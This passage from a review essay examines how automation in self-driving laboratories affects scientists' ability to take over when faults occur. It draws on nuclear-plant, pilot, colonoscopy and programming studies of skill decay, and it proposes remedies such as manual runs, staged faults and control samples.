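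Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect on licensed operating crews in a full nuclear power station simulator. Two years earlier, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had asked why design advice seemed "wedded to a model of questionable predictive value".

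The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three levels of help from a computer that worked through the procedure. During the test, which took about half an hour, a valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the computer could not continue. The crew had to work out that they could close another valve in the line, which wasn't obvious, and some crews never did. Later in the session, a simulated disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown opened the relief valves again, and the crew had to deal with the same fault each time.

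Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that crews handled the failure worse when the computer had been doing more of the work. The crews' workload did not detectably change with the degree of automation, and their awareness of the situation increased with it.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important is that the plant had failed, but the computer guiding the procedure had not. In a fair test of the lumberjack effect, the computer would have stopped working or given wrong advice. They also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. After each session, the experimenters asked operators how important various readings had been and compared their answers with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance and included only eight crews. Finally, operators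 reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down.

In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts. To answer the objection about sample size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They still found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They have since argued that the operators' impressions could reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or dislike of it.

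The reply answers the objection about sample size fairly well, but it cannot answer the objection that the wrong thing failed, because more data from the same series would have the same problem. How automation affects operators' awareness is unsettled even within the nuclear industry. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that the more automated ones improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered awareness.

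The objection about what failed in the nuclear study partly supports applying its result to self-driving laboratories. When a rack jams, the equipment has failed and the software cannot continue, which closely matches what happened to the crews. The nuclear result is therefore a reason to doubt that a highly automated laboratory makes jams harder to fix. When the optimiser makes poor choices or the software misreads a pattern, the automation itself has failed, and the student experiments are the closer comparison. In those cases, the evidence for the lumberjack effect is moderate at best.

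Neither group of participants is much like a laboratory's supervisors. The crews were licensed professionals who worked together in a control room, while a graduate student supervising a laboratory may be alone and asleep. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI can automate everything from gathering information to specifying the action, and that nobody yet knows whether the classical effects persist when it does. A laboratory where a language model designs the experiments and reads the results is close to that level of automation.

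It may also matter which parts of the automation keep running during the take-over. Bainbridge described a study in which pilots reported that, with the autopilot on, they planned less deeply when conditions around the aircraft were abnormal but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The suggested explanation was that the autopilot then freed them to think. Software that kept holding the furnaces at the right temperature and protecting the other samples would similarly free a student to think about a jammed vial.

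### When stopping is cheap

The strongest objection to comparing laboratories with cockpits and power stations is that most experiments can stop. If a run halts safely and loses nothing by waiting, the supervisor can spend an hour working out what happened, ask a colleague, or leave the fault until morning. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for such processes.

A rough calculation supports the objection. The A-Lab's published counts imply about 84 failed tasks in 16 months. If each one had stopped the whole laboratory for eight hours until somebody arrived, the total loss would have been 28 days, or about 6% of the period. The real loss from waiting was probably smaller, since a failed task doesn't necessarily stop other work and some faults happen when people are already in the room.

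A pause also makes it safer for operators to work slowly. In the teleoperation study, operators became more cautious and took longer over successive runs, and their success rate rose, though practice must have helped too.

People who make this objection can quote Bainbridge's remark that humans without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, but the remark is partly a joke. Her evidence was the ingenuity of the researchers whose proposals she had just reviewed, not the performance of operators with plenty of time. Elsewhere in the paper, she argued that people can devise new strategies for unusual situations only if they know the process well. A pause gives the supervisor time to look up a wiring diagram or work out the state of the run, but it won't supply knowledge of chemistry that the supervisor never had.

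Being able to stop a run with little loss therefore removes much of the out-of-the-loop problem, but not the problem of skill. It also requires that the experiment stop when the machine does and that something trigger the stop, and some laboratory runs do not meet these conditions.

### Chemistry that carries on

A robot can stop at once, but the material it was handling may keep changing. How much this matters depends on how long the take-over lasts. Suppose the student needs 10 minutes to wake up and log in, 15 to understand the state of the run, 15 to diagnose the fault and 2 to steer the arm, for a total of 42 minutes. The rates in the following cases are invented but realistic.

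If a robot is 42 minutes late unloading a batch of powders that should be heated for four hours, the heating lasts 17.5% longer than planned. Switching the furnace off doesn't restore the recipe, because the powders then cool slowly through temperatures at which other compounds may form. The batch may be useless as a test of the recipe, but the laboratory can usually make it again, so it loses a few samples and some furnace time.

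A reactive intermediate, a short-lived substance that forms partway through a reaction, is much less forgiving. If half of it decays every 10 minutes, the share left after *t* minutes is

2^(−*t*/10),

which is about 5% after 42 minutes. To keep 90% of it, the student would have to finish the whole take-over in about a minute and a half. Training would not close that gap. The machine needs an automatic response, such as adding a chemical that halts the reaction. This is Bainbridge's rule for failures that are too fast for people, applied to a flask.

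Living cultures are also hard to pause. Bacteria that double every 30 minutes would multiply about 2.6 times during the take-over, and would run out of food if the student left them for eight hours. Cooling slows their growth, but chilled cells may behave differently when they warm up, which could affect the experiment's results.

In each case an automatic response can usually make the run safe by sacrificing the sample, so the supervisor does not face the sort of emergency that pilots do. The loss is small for a common powder, but it could be large for a culture that has taken six weeks to grow, and a laboratory might then reasonably want someone nearby who can save it.

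Stopping the machine can itself be risky. An arm that freezes while pouring may leave a bottle tilted, and a pump that stops may leave reagents sitting in a hot tube. The reset button in Wu and colleagues' system returns the arm to a neutral position, but the operator has to watch because the arm could hit something on the way.

### Faults that never trigger a stop

Being able to stop the system with little loss does not protect against a fault that the software doesn't recognise. A worn dispenser whose effects the optimiser masks will not stop the system for weeks, and a misread X-ray pattern may never stop it. When somebody notices, there may be no hurry, because the data are already damaged.

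Such a takeover largely involves reconstructing what happened. A supervisor dealing with a jammed robot needs to know the laboratory's current state, but one who discovers a worn dispenser needs to know the laboratory's state on every day since someone last checked the dispenser. If the laboratory completes 12 experiments a day and the last good check was 15 days ago, 180 results are suspect. The optimiser also used earlier results to choose later experiments, so even a correctly measured experiment may have been a poor choice.

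The supervisor could discard all 180 results and lose 15 days of work, or keep them unchanged and leave false recipes in the model. A third option might be to correct the recorded recipes. If the dispenser delivered 100% of the requested volume at the last check and delivers 86% now, the supervisor can assume steady wear and estimate what it delivered each day.

That works only if the diagnosis is right. Suppose the dispenser clogged suddenly on day 12 instead of wearing down gradually. The recipes recorded over the first 11 days would then be accurate, and the correction would make them wrong, cutting the recorded volume by about a tenth by day 11. Repeated control samples could distinguish the two cases, because their yield would drift under steady wear but drop abruptly after a clog. Without them, the supervisor would have to check the log or the dispenser for signs of a clog, and would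 need to know enough about both to recognise those signs.

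## How the needed skills fade or are never learned

People usually learn how dispensers clog by unclogging them. A chemist who cleaned dispensers for years may forget this after several more years of supervising a robot that uses them, which is skill decay. A student who joined after the robot arrived may supervise it without ever having learned how dispensers clog. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), a paper on human and machine thinking, notes that medical educators now call this failure to acquire skill "never-skilling".

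A chemist whose skills have faded and a student who never learned them may handle a fault equally badly, but researchers need different evidence to identify each problem. They can detect skill decay by testing the same person before and after a period without practice. To detect a failure to acquire skill, they have to compare people who trained with the machine and people who trained without it. The chemist can get rusty within months, while the student's lack of skill may not matter until the chemist has left.

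### Riding on older skills

In 1983 many automated plants still employed operators who had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which nobody could expect later operators to have. If so, an early automated plant's good record partly reflected training it no longer provided, and the record could stay good until those operators retired.

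Laboratories could lose hands-on skills sooner than industrial plants did. A plant operator might stay for thirty years, but a doctoral student leaves after about five. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians often do the daily physical work of science, while professors spend more of their time at a desk. So the people most likely to answer a robot's messages are also the ones who leave soonest. Professors who learned everything by hand may stay for decades, but they probably aren't on call at night.

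The most direct application of this idea to self-driving laboratories comes from da Silva and colleagues, who define deskilling as the gradual loss of hands-on experimental expertise as automated systems take over physical and mental tasks. In their account, experienced scientists can rely for a while on skills from years of manual work, but will begin to lose them through disuse. Young scientists who start out in self-driving laboratories may never develop these skills. Da Silva and colleagues also describe how over-reliance on AI could let in systematic errors that deskilled scientists then fail to recognise.

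The article is an opinion piece with no new data. The surveys it cites asked researchers about AI in general, and none tested anyone's skill in a self-driving laboratory. It supports the claim that skills fade with the adage "use it or lose it", but doesn't specify how fast they fade or which go first.

Other papers make similar predictions. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) argues that more self-driving laboratories would make hands-on experience more necessary, because users need an intuition for how experiments go wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, warns that over-reliance could produce scientists who cannot critically evaluate automated results. It adds that access to these laboratories for hands-on training is uneven. Evidence for these predictions has to come from elsewhere.

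### What a supervisor might lose

The most obvious skill at stake is handling, such as drawing up a thick liquid without bubbles or getting a vial out of a tight holder. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people can use but find hard to put into words. Hou and colleagues interviewed scientists who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion experiments and described how a capsule can feel right or wrong to someone holding it with precision tools.

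Troubleshooting an instrument means finding the cause of a fault, such as whether a vial is stuck because the gripper is tilted or because the sample boiled over. This skill depends on having seen the instrument go wrong in several ways.

Judging data includes knowing which results to re-examine. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that scientists learn this from repeated experience with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data, which teaches them what to expect and so makes anomalies stand out. The chemists who noticed that Mg₃NiO₄ lacked a peak at 21.1° had this kind of experience.

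Another skill is knowing how a material should behave, such as how quickly a mixture normally thickens or at what concentration a stock solution turns cloudy. Ginkgo's staff needed this knowledge to think of testing their stock solutions for precipitation.

Handling is the skill that robots take over most completely, and a supervisor may be able to do without it. The harder question is whether people develop the other three skills through handling. Someone might learn from a plot that a solution precipitates in the cold, or might think of it only after scraping solid off the bottom of a flask. King takes the more worried view, arguing that junior scientists build expertise by preparing samples, inspecting data, writing code and doing other apparently routine work.

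### Pilots who could still fly

Airline pilots give some idea of which skills last. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly by hand from the basic instruments, but only two said they still practised it even sometimes.

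The pilots' hand-flying had held up well. During the arrival at the airport, they strayed by more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, and from 7 of 48 when flying by hand from the basic instruments. They missed one assigned altitude with the autopilot on and five by hand. Neither difference was statistically significant. The main exception was holding speed after an abandoned landing, when they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

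Casner and colleagues then took away the navigation computer, leaving the pilots with older radio beacons, which none of the 16 still practised using. All but one could tune the radio correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of the flight. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

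The researchers also created instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. With a faulty heading indicator, 15 noticed a problem and nine diagnosed it. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better.

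In the simulator, physical skills were among those that lasted best, while keeping track of the process and diagnosing faults went badly. This corrects Bainbridge in one respect, because she expected physical skills to deteriorate through disuse, particularly the size and timing of control movements.

But the experiment can't prove that the pilots' skills decayed, since nobody had tested them before they got used to automation. Finding the right point to abandon a landing may simply be harder than holding an altitude. Casner and colleagues describe an older study, from 1971, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, but had become significantly worse at skills such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position.

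Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suspect that pilots who stop following the automation lose their skills, while those who follow it closely keep them. The correlation could also arise because tired or less able pilots both daydream more and navigate worse.

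The pattern seen in the pilots probably applies to trained laboratory scientists more closely than the percentages do. An experienced chemist who has not used a pipette for two years can probably still pipette, but may be slow to work out which samples a fault has affected, or may notice a strange reading and not check it against another instrument. The loss could be worse than it was for the pilots, because airline pilots have to follow what the automation is doing, which this group did for some 600 hours a year. A student whose robot runs overnight does not have to follow it.

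The result provides almost no evidence about newcomers. Casner and colleagues warn that it depends on pilots having first mastered hand-flying, and that any cut in that early training could invalidate it.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

Unlike the pilot study, the colonoscopy study includes a measurement from before the automation arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

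*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

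The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change. So the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of them, although it was too small to rule that out.

At the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said that this sharp rise in workload, rather than the AI, might have caused the drop (Science Media Centre, 2025).

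The examinations with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. A review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If AI had been the only change and had not affected the doctors' own ability, the detection rate with it on should have been around 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors tested without it had already come to depend on it. Busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas would also lower detection rates both with and without AI.

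Even if the AI did cause the drop, disuse is a poor explanation. The doctors did almost half of their later examinations without help, and three months is a short time to forget what they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated, focused and responsible when the AI was off, which looks more like a change of habit than a lost skill. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI help.

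Looking for small growths on a video is fairly similar to searching diffraction patterns or camera pictures for the one that is wrong. A scientist used to having software flag the bad ones may search less carefully when the software is off. But the A-Lab's builders later re-analysed 40 patterns by hand with no apparent trouble. The study is a reason to test for such an effect in laboratories, but it can't show how large the effect would be, because it covered only one AI system and 19 doctors, and a national policy changed partway through.

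### Programmers learning with AI help

The best evidence about newcomers comes from a randomised experiment in programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who already wrote Python regularly and gave them two tasks using Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had a chatbot that could write the complete answer. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible, then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

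The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the available marks (*p* = 0.01), and did not finish significantly sooner. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors while working and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

Finding errors is the skill that the supervisor of a self-driving laboratory needs most. If the robot retries a failed transfer without reporting it, or the software excludes bad samples before a student sees them, the student gets clean data but no practice at finding errors.

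Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants and grouped them by how they used the chatbot. The groups' quiz scores differed widely. Four people who had the chatbot write the code averaged 39%. Four who kept asking it to find or check their errors averaged 24% and were the slowest of all. Seven who asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions. But the results are consistent with a trial that *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites, in which students learned more, and faster, from an AI tutor than in a well-taught class. The designers had made sure that students did the reasoning steps themselves.

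How far this result applies to self-driving laboratories depends on what the machine takes away from the student. The experiment lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards, whereas a doctorate takes years and gives a student many chances to catch up. Participants were also learning a software library, which involves no work with glassware. Unlike the chatbot, a robot gives students more results to learn from. Someone who sees the results of a hundred reactions a night may learn much faster how the chemistry normally behaves than someone who can run three a day. The study therefore supports the worry about troubleshooting better than the worry about knowing materials.

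A laboratory that looked only at output would probably not notice either problem. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work while only one of them is learning. The users who qualified for contests that ban AI seemed to be those who had used it alongside practice rather than in place of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that employers can see people using the skills they already have but have no good record of whether beginners are forming new ones.

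People's skill without AI is hard to measure, even in a study designed to measure it, because some participants use AI when asked not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people asked to work without AI used it. In the next trial run, about a quarter still did, despite a sterner warning.

### How often a fault comes round

Programmers without AI learned from errors because they kept meeting them. How often a laboratory's staff meet a given fault depends on the machine, and a simple illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose a laboratory does *N* runs a day, each with a probability *p* of a fault, and a share *q* of all faults are of one type, such as a clogged dispenser. If *k* people take turns on call, each of them meets a clog on average once every

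*k* / (*Npq*) days.

Suppose a lab does 100 runs a day and 5% of them have a fault, which makes five faults a day. If a tenth of the faults are clogs, someone has to deal with a clog every two days, and each person in a team of four deals with one every eight days. If engineers cut the fault rate to 0.1%, each person deals with a clog once every 400 days.

| Runs with a fault | Share of faults of this type | Each person meets it every | Expected number in a four-year doctorate |
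|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 8 days | 183 |
| 1% | 10% | 40 days | 37 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 400 days | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4,000 days | 0.4 |

For a trained scientist, the time between faults matters most, because skills fade during it. Mengelkoch's pilots had lost much of their procedural skill after four months. If skill at troubleshooting a robot fades at a similar rate, which nobody has checked, each person would need to deal with a clog about every 120 days to stay in practice. In this example, that happens when about one run in 300 has a fault. If faults are rarer, the work alone would not give people enough practice.

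The last column matters more for a newcomer. The teleoperation beginners needed six attempts before they all succeeded. Six clogs would take seven weeks to occur in the 5% laboratory but more than six years in the 0.1% one. A student would have a 69% chance of never meeting the rare fault in the bottom row.

This is why frequent faults in today's laboratories may train staff unintentionally, and why that training may disappear as laboratories become more reliable. Staff in a single laboratory can also get regular practice with some faults and very little with others. By the A-Lab's published counts, its X-ray step had about 32 unrecoverable exceptions in roughly 16 months, while heating in a controlled gas had two. If four people shared these equally, each would face an X-ray problem every two months and a gas-furnace problem every two years and eight months. The gas furnace failed far more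 often per task, but the laboratory rarely used it.

In the formula, practice depends on the number of faults per person, so Bainbridge's prediction could fail if laboratories add machines as the machines become more reliable. A team supervising fifty machines would see as many clogs as a team supervising one machine that clogged fifty times as often. A laboratory could also keep one person in practice by sending every clog to its best troubleshooter. At a fault rate of 0.1%, that person would get one every 100 days, which is often enough by the four-month standard, but the other three would get no practice.

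But an operator can meet a fault without learning from it. Bainbridge observed that people who follow a computer's advice get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". An operator could clear a hundred jams by picking from the A-Lab software's list of options and still not know what to do about one that the list doesn't cover. The calculation also leaves out silent faults, which operators can't learn from until someone finds them.

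Building their own machine also gave some supervisors practice with its failures, but fewer may build one in future. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a scientific goal and designs the laboratory's layout, a simulation of it, the robots' skills and the experimental workflow. The system is meant to free researchers from configuring and programming the equipment by hand. A supervisor of such a laboratory might have no experience with its robots until one of them stops.

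### What scientists in automated laboratories report

There appears to be no published test of whether scientists in self-driving laboratories lose skills or fail to learn them, and no survey asking them how their skills have changed. The nearest evidence is a handful of interview studies, which can show what people think is happening to their work but not how well they would cope without the machine.

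The closest evidence comes from Tian and Sterman's nine interviews in biofoundries. They conclude that automation removes sensory cues and changes troubleshooting from hands-on work done on the spot to predicting, interpreting and asking others. This changes which skills people practise, but it does not necessarily mean that they are worse at finding faults.

The interviews also contain evidence against a rapid loss of bench skills. Two founders of academic biofoundries said that researchers get an experiment working by hand before they write the robot's version. In labs that work this way, newcomers who develop a new protocol still learn at the bench, though a student who reuses somebody else's robot program could skip that stage.

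*The Cycle of Doubt*, a study based on observing scientists in a laboratory, suggests how troubleshooting knowledge spreads. When data went wrong, the scientists tended to blame themselves before looking for outside causes, and they got the information they needed mainly from colleagues doing similar tasks. Automation could disturb both habits. A student who did not prepare the sample has no technique of their own to question, and an engineer who looks after the only robot has no colleagues in the building doing similar work.

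Douglas (2025), in *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research*, interviewed 18 people at Australia's national science agency in 2022 and 2023 and analysed 16 of the interviews. The interviewees were hesitant to automate data analysis, so they were presumably still practising their judgement of data then. Language models have improved greatly since, and the same people might answer differently now. *Ethics of Autonomous Experimental Systems* reports interviews with bioengineers and materials scientists around New York, but these were also about attitudes to automation.

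A proper test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give doctoral students from automated and conventional laboratories the same misbehaving instrument or misread diffraction pattern, and compare how often each group finds the problem. The groups would differ in other ways, since students who like robots may choose automated laboratories, but the result would still be more useful than another prediction.

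### Skills that stop mattering

Some people think losing bench skills would matter little. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo says in a promotional video that it aims to make the laboratory bench extinct. A founder who heads a commercial biofoundry told Tian and Sterman that designing an experiment and analysing its data are "the scientific part", while carrying it out is just going through the steps. He thought that a long apprenticeship at the bench can lead scientists to measure their worth by what they can do with their hands. He has a business reason to say so, but Bainbridge also noticed that operators' status depends on their skill, and people can defend a skill for that reason after it has stopped being useful.

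The stronger, reskilling argument is that scientists gain other abilities in exchange. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote and evaluated exam questions. The human work shifted from writing questions to specifying the task, analysing failures and deciding how to judge the results. The paper compares this with bioinformatics, which became a profession in the 1990s when sequencing data created a need for people who understood both biology and computing.

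Programmers report gains of this kind. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI to do work that had previously been beyond their reach. One scientist Hou and colleagues interviewed, a psychologist with no expertise in computer vision, was using ChatGPT for a project in that field. She said she no longer had to know every single thing. These are self-reports of what people can do with help, so they can't be compared directly with Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which measured what people understood without it.

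The new skills may well be real and still not replace the old ones. Bioinformaticians had to learn computing, but they also had to know biology. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* includes subject expertise among the requirements of its new role. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to people. A supervisor who has become excellent at specifying experiments has gained a valuable skill, but would still have misread Ginkgo's early data if they couldn't tell a precipitate from a bad recipe.

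*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that society can do without some skills. If cars drive themselves safely, it may not matter that people forget how to drive. The paper says science is different because humans need enough tacit knowledge to evaluate a machine's surprising proposals. The case for keeping that human skill would be weaker if a second instrument or an independent program could catch the same errors more reliably, although someone would still have to judge whether the second check was any good.

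King compares the matter to electronics, since experimental scientists do not understand every transistor in their instruments and nobody thinks they should. The comparison works because transistors rarely fail, and when one does, a technician can replace the whole circuit board without finding the faulty part. Dispenser faults could become as easy to handle if the dispenser weighed its own output and the laboratory kept a spare. Pipetting by hand might then matter about as much as soldering does now. Reading a diffraction pattern is much further from becoming that unimportant. Replacing a part does not help when the software names the wrong compound, and in the A-Lab's case it took chemists who knew the field to see that anything had failed.

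## Ways to keep scientists able to intervene

The simplest way to stop a skill from fading is to keep using it. Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and said that if the idea was "laughable", they would need a simulator instead. Researchers who build self-driving laboratories have since proposed other remedies, such as models that chemists can edit and software that handles faults by itself. Most of these proposals are meant to make experiments better or safer, and hardly anyone has tested whether they keep people able to step in.

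### Manual runs and cheap copies

A laboratory could follow Bainbridge's first suggestion by having each supervisor make a sample by hand every two weeks, from weighing to measurement. This would maintain handling skills and knowledge of how the materials behave. Repeating a recipe the robot has already run would also check the machine, since a difference between the two samples may reveal a fault. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* similarly recommends that students reproduce known results at the bench, even where a model already predicts them accurately. It points out that schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived.

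The main drawback is the time this takes. If a manual sample takes half a day, four supervisors would together spend 52 days a year on it, or nearly a quarter of one person's working year.

Simulators can give scientists practice at freeing a jammed robot, which making samples by hand does not. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that learning to react quickly and accurately required a realistic one. Still pictures are enough for learning to recognise faults visible in a single view, such as a tilted vial. To learn to spot a slow drift in yield, a trainee would have to watch weeks of readings played back at high speed.

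In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues describe "frugal twins", which are simplified, low-cost physical versions of powerful automated systems. A research group can develop and troubleshoot a procedure on one before sending it to a central facility. Some low-cost systems, such as Legolas and Educational ARES, are meant for teaching. A student could clog, misalign and repair such a machine without risking an expensive instrument, though a cheap pump may not clog in the same way as the pump in the full system. Canty and colleagues warn that a purely digital copy gradually stops matching reality.

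Scientists can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can practise solving problems with the information they have. Bainbridge therefore concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Suppose the yields on a plate suddenly halve. The cause could be a bad stock solution, a failing dispenser or a drifting detector. Remeasuring an old sample tests the detector in minutes, dispensing water onto a balance tests the dispenser, and mixing a fresh solution tests the stock. Someone who has learned to list the possible causes and start with the quickest test can use the same method on faults that aren't in any manual.

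The evidence for such training is mixed. Bainbridge cited research showing that practice in recognising faults does not prepare people to deal with unknown ones or to choose the right response. In Wu and colleagues' test, beginners learned to steer a robot arm within six short runs, so simulators look promising for that part of a take-over. But the airline pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings were no better at diagnosing faults than those who didn't. Canty and colleagues recommend frugal twins for teaching but report no test of what people learn from them.

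### Staged faults

A laboratory can also create faults on purpose for the supervisor to find. On a practice day, a colleague might dilute a stock solution, partly block a tube or give the X-ray software the wrong list of candidate phases. This mainly counters complacency. Students in the spacecraft simulation grew warier after seeing the alarm system fail, but only of the kind of failure they had seen, so a laboratory would need to vary the faults.

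A laboratory could not rehearse every fault. The earlier calculation suggested that a person might need to deal with a particular fault about every four months to stay in practice. Four supervisors practising ten kinds of fault would therefore need 120 exercises a year. If each exercise takes an hour for the supervisor and another for the colleague who sets it up, that is 240 hours, or 30 working days. Doubling the number of faults would double the time needed, which is another reason to train supervisors in general strategies.

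Slipping faults into real runs without warning is risky, although it would show what people do at 3 a.m., which a planned exercise doesn't. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. People may also mistake real faults for drills. If a real silent fault occurs every 400 days and the laboratory stages one every 40, ten out of eleven faults will be drills, and a tired supervisor may assume that the next one is too. The laboratory would also have to keep the staged results away from the optimiser, which would otherwise learn from them.

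Planting errors in the data for experts to find is safer, because nothing physical has to break. The A-Lab's experts reviewed 1,351 X-ray scans for the Precursor Genome. Adding 27 scans with deliberately wrong interpretations would have increased their work by 2%, and the laboratory could have told the experts about each one as soon as they scored it. The results would have shown roughly what share of wrong readings the experts catch.

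The evidence for staged faults comes from experiments in which students supervised a simulation for a few hours. It is unknown whether they would stay wary for months in a laboratory.

### Making faults easy to see

Noticing an obvious fault takes little skill or attention. The fixed control sample in the dispenser example makes the fault obvious. In a laboratory that runs 12 experiments a day, one daily control uses about 8% of the capacity.

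Averaging several controls makes smaller drifts visible. If single readings scatter with a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* readings scatters by only

*σ* / √*n*.

If one control can reveal a drop in yield of three points, the average of nine can reveal a drop of one point. A laboratory that runs one control a day needs nine days to collect them, so it has to choose between catching large faults quickly and catching small ones at all, unless it pays for more controls.

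Canty and colleagues report that only a fraction of self-driving laboratories run repeated validation experiments to guard against systematic errors, even though control samples are cheap. There are no standards for such checks and no incentives to run them. Many laboratories must also meet outside funders' goals, which leaves little time to repeat other groups' studies.

Controls don't catch every kind of error. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper proposing a safety framework for these laboratories, describes an AI-directed synthesis that made the intended product along with an unexpected ring-shaped molecule of the same mass. The laboratory identified its products by mass spectrometry, which measures mass and so could not tell the two apart. The system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. A control sample of the pure product would have looked normal, because the instrument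 was working correctly. The remedy was to add a second method, nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass by their structure.

*Safe-SDL* also proposes ending every physical operation with a check that the machine has reached the intended state, within a set tolerance. If it hasn't, the system aborts the operation and logs the failure. Suppose a balance weighed each dose from the worn dispenser and the tolerance was 5%. The run would stop on the sixth day, when the dose was 6% short. Without the check, the optimiser would have hidden the wear for more than three weeks.

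A tight tolerance also stops runs when nothing is wrong. If good doses normally scatter by 2%, about one in 80 will fall outside the 5% limit by chance, so a machine that dispenses 100 doses a day would average more than one false stop daily. Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms give operators practice, but she also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people.

She also passed on control-room designers' suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the operator's panel and use software displays only for details. A laboratory could do this by fitting a heater with a thermometer that has its own dial. This costs very little and gives the supervisor one reading that errors in the laboratory's software cannot affect.

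### Scientists who help choose the experiments

Checks like these help people notice a fault, but do nothing to keep them thinking about the chemistry between faults. One way to do that is to give scientists a say in which experiments the machine runs. Huerta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The convergent laboratory*, describe a project by Kim and colleagues that searched for catalysts to turn carbon dioxide into useful hydrocarbons. Robots made powders of metal alloys, and the equipment could test 30 catalysts in two hours. The team used a "glass-box" model to predict which ones would work. A model of this type adds up a separate contribution from each property of the catalyst:

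score = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃) + …

Each *f* is a curve that a chemist can look at and redraw on screen. One property might be how strongly carbon monoxide sticks to the metal. If its curve has a bump that makes no chemical sense, perhaps because of a few bad measurements, the chemist can flatten it, which changes the model's predictions.

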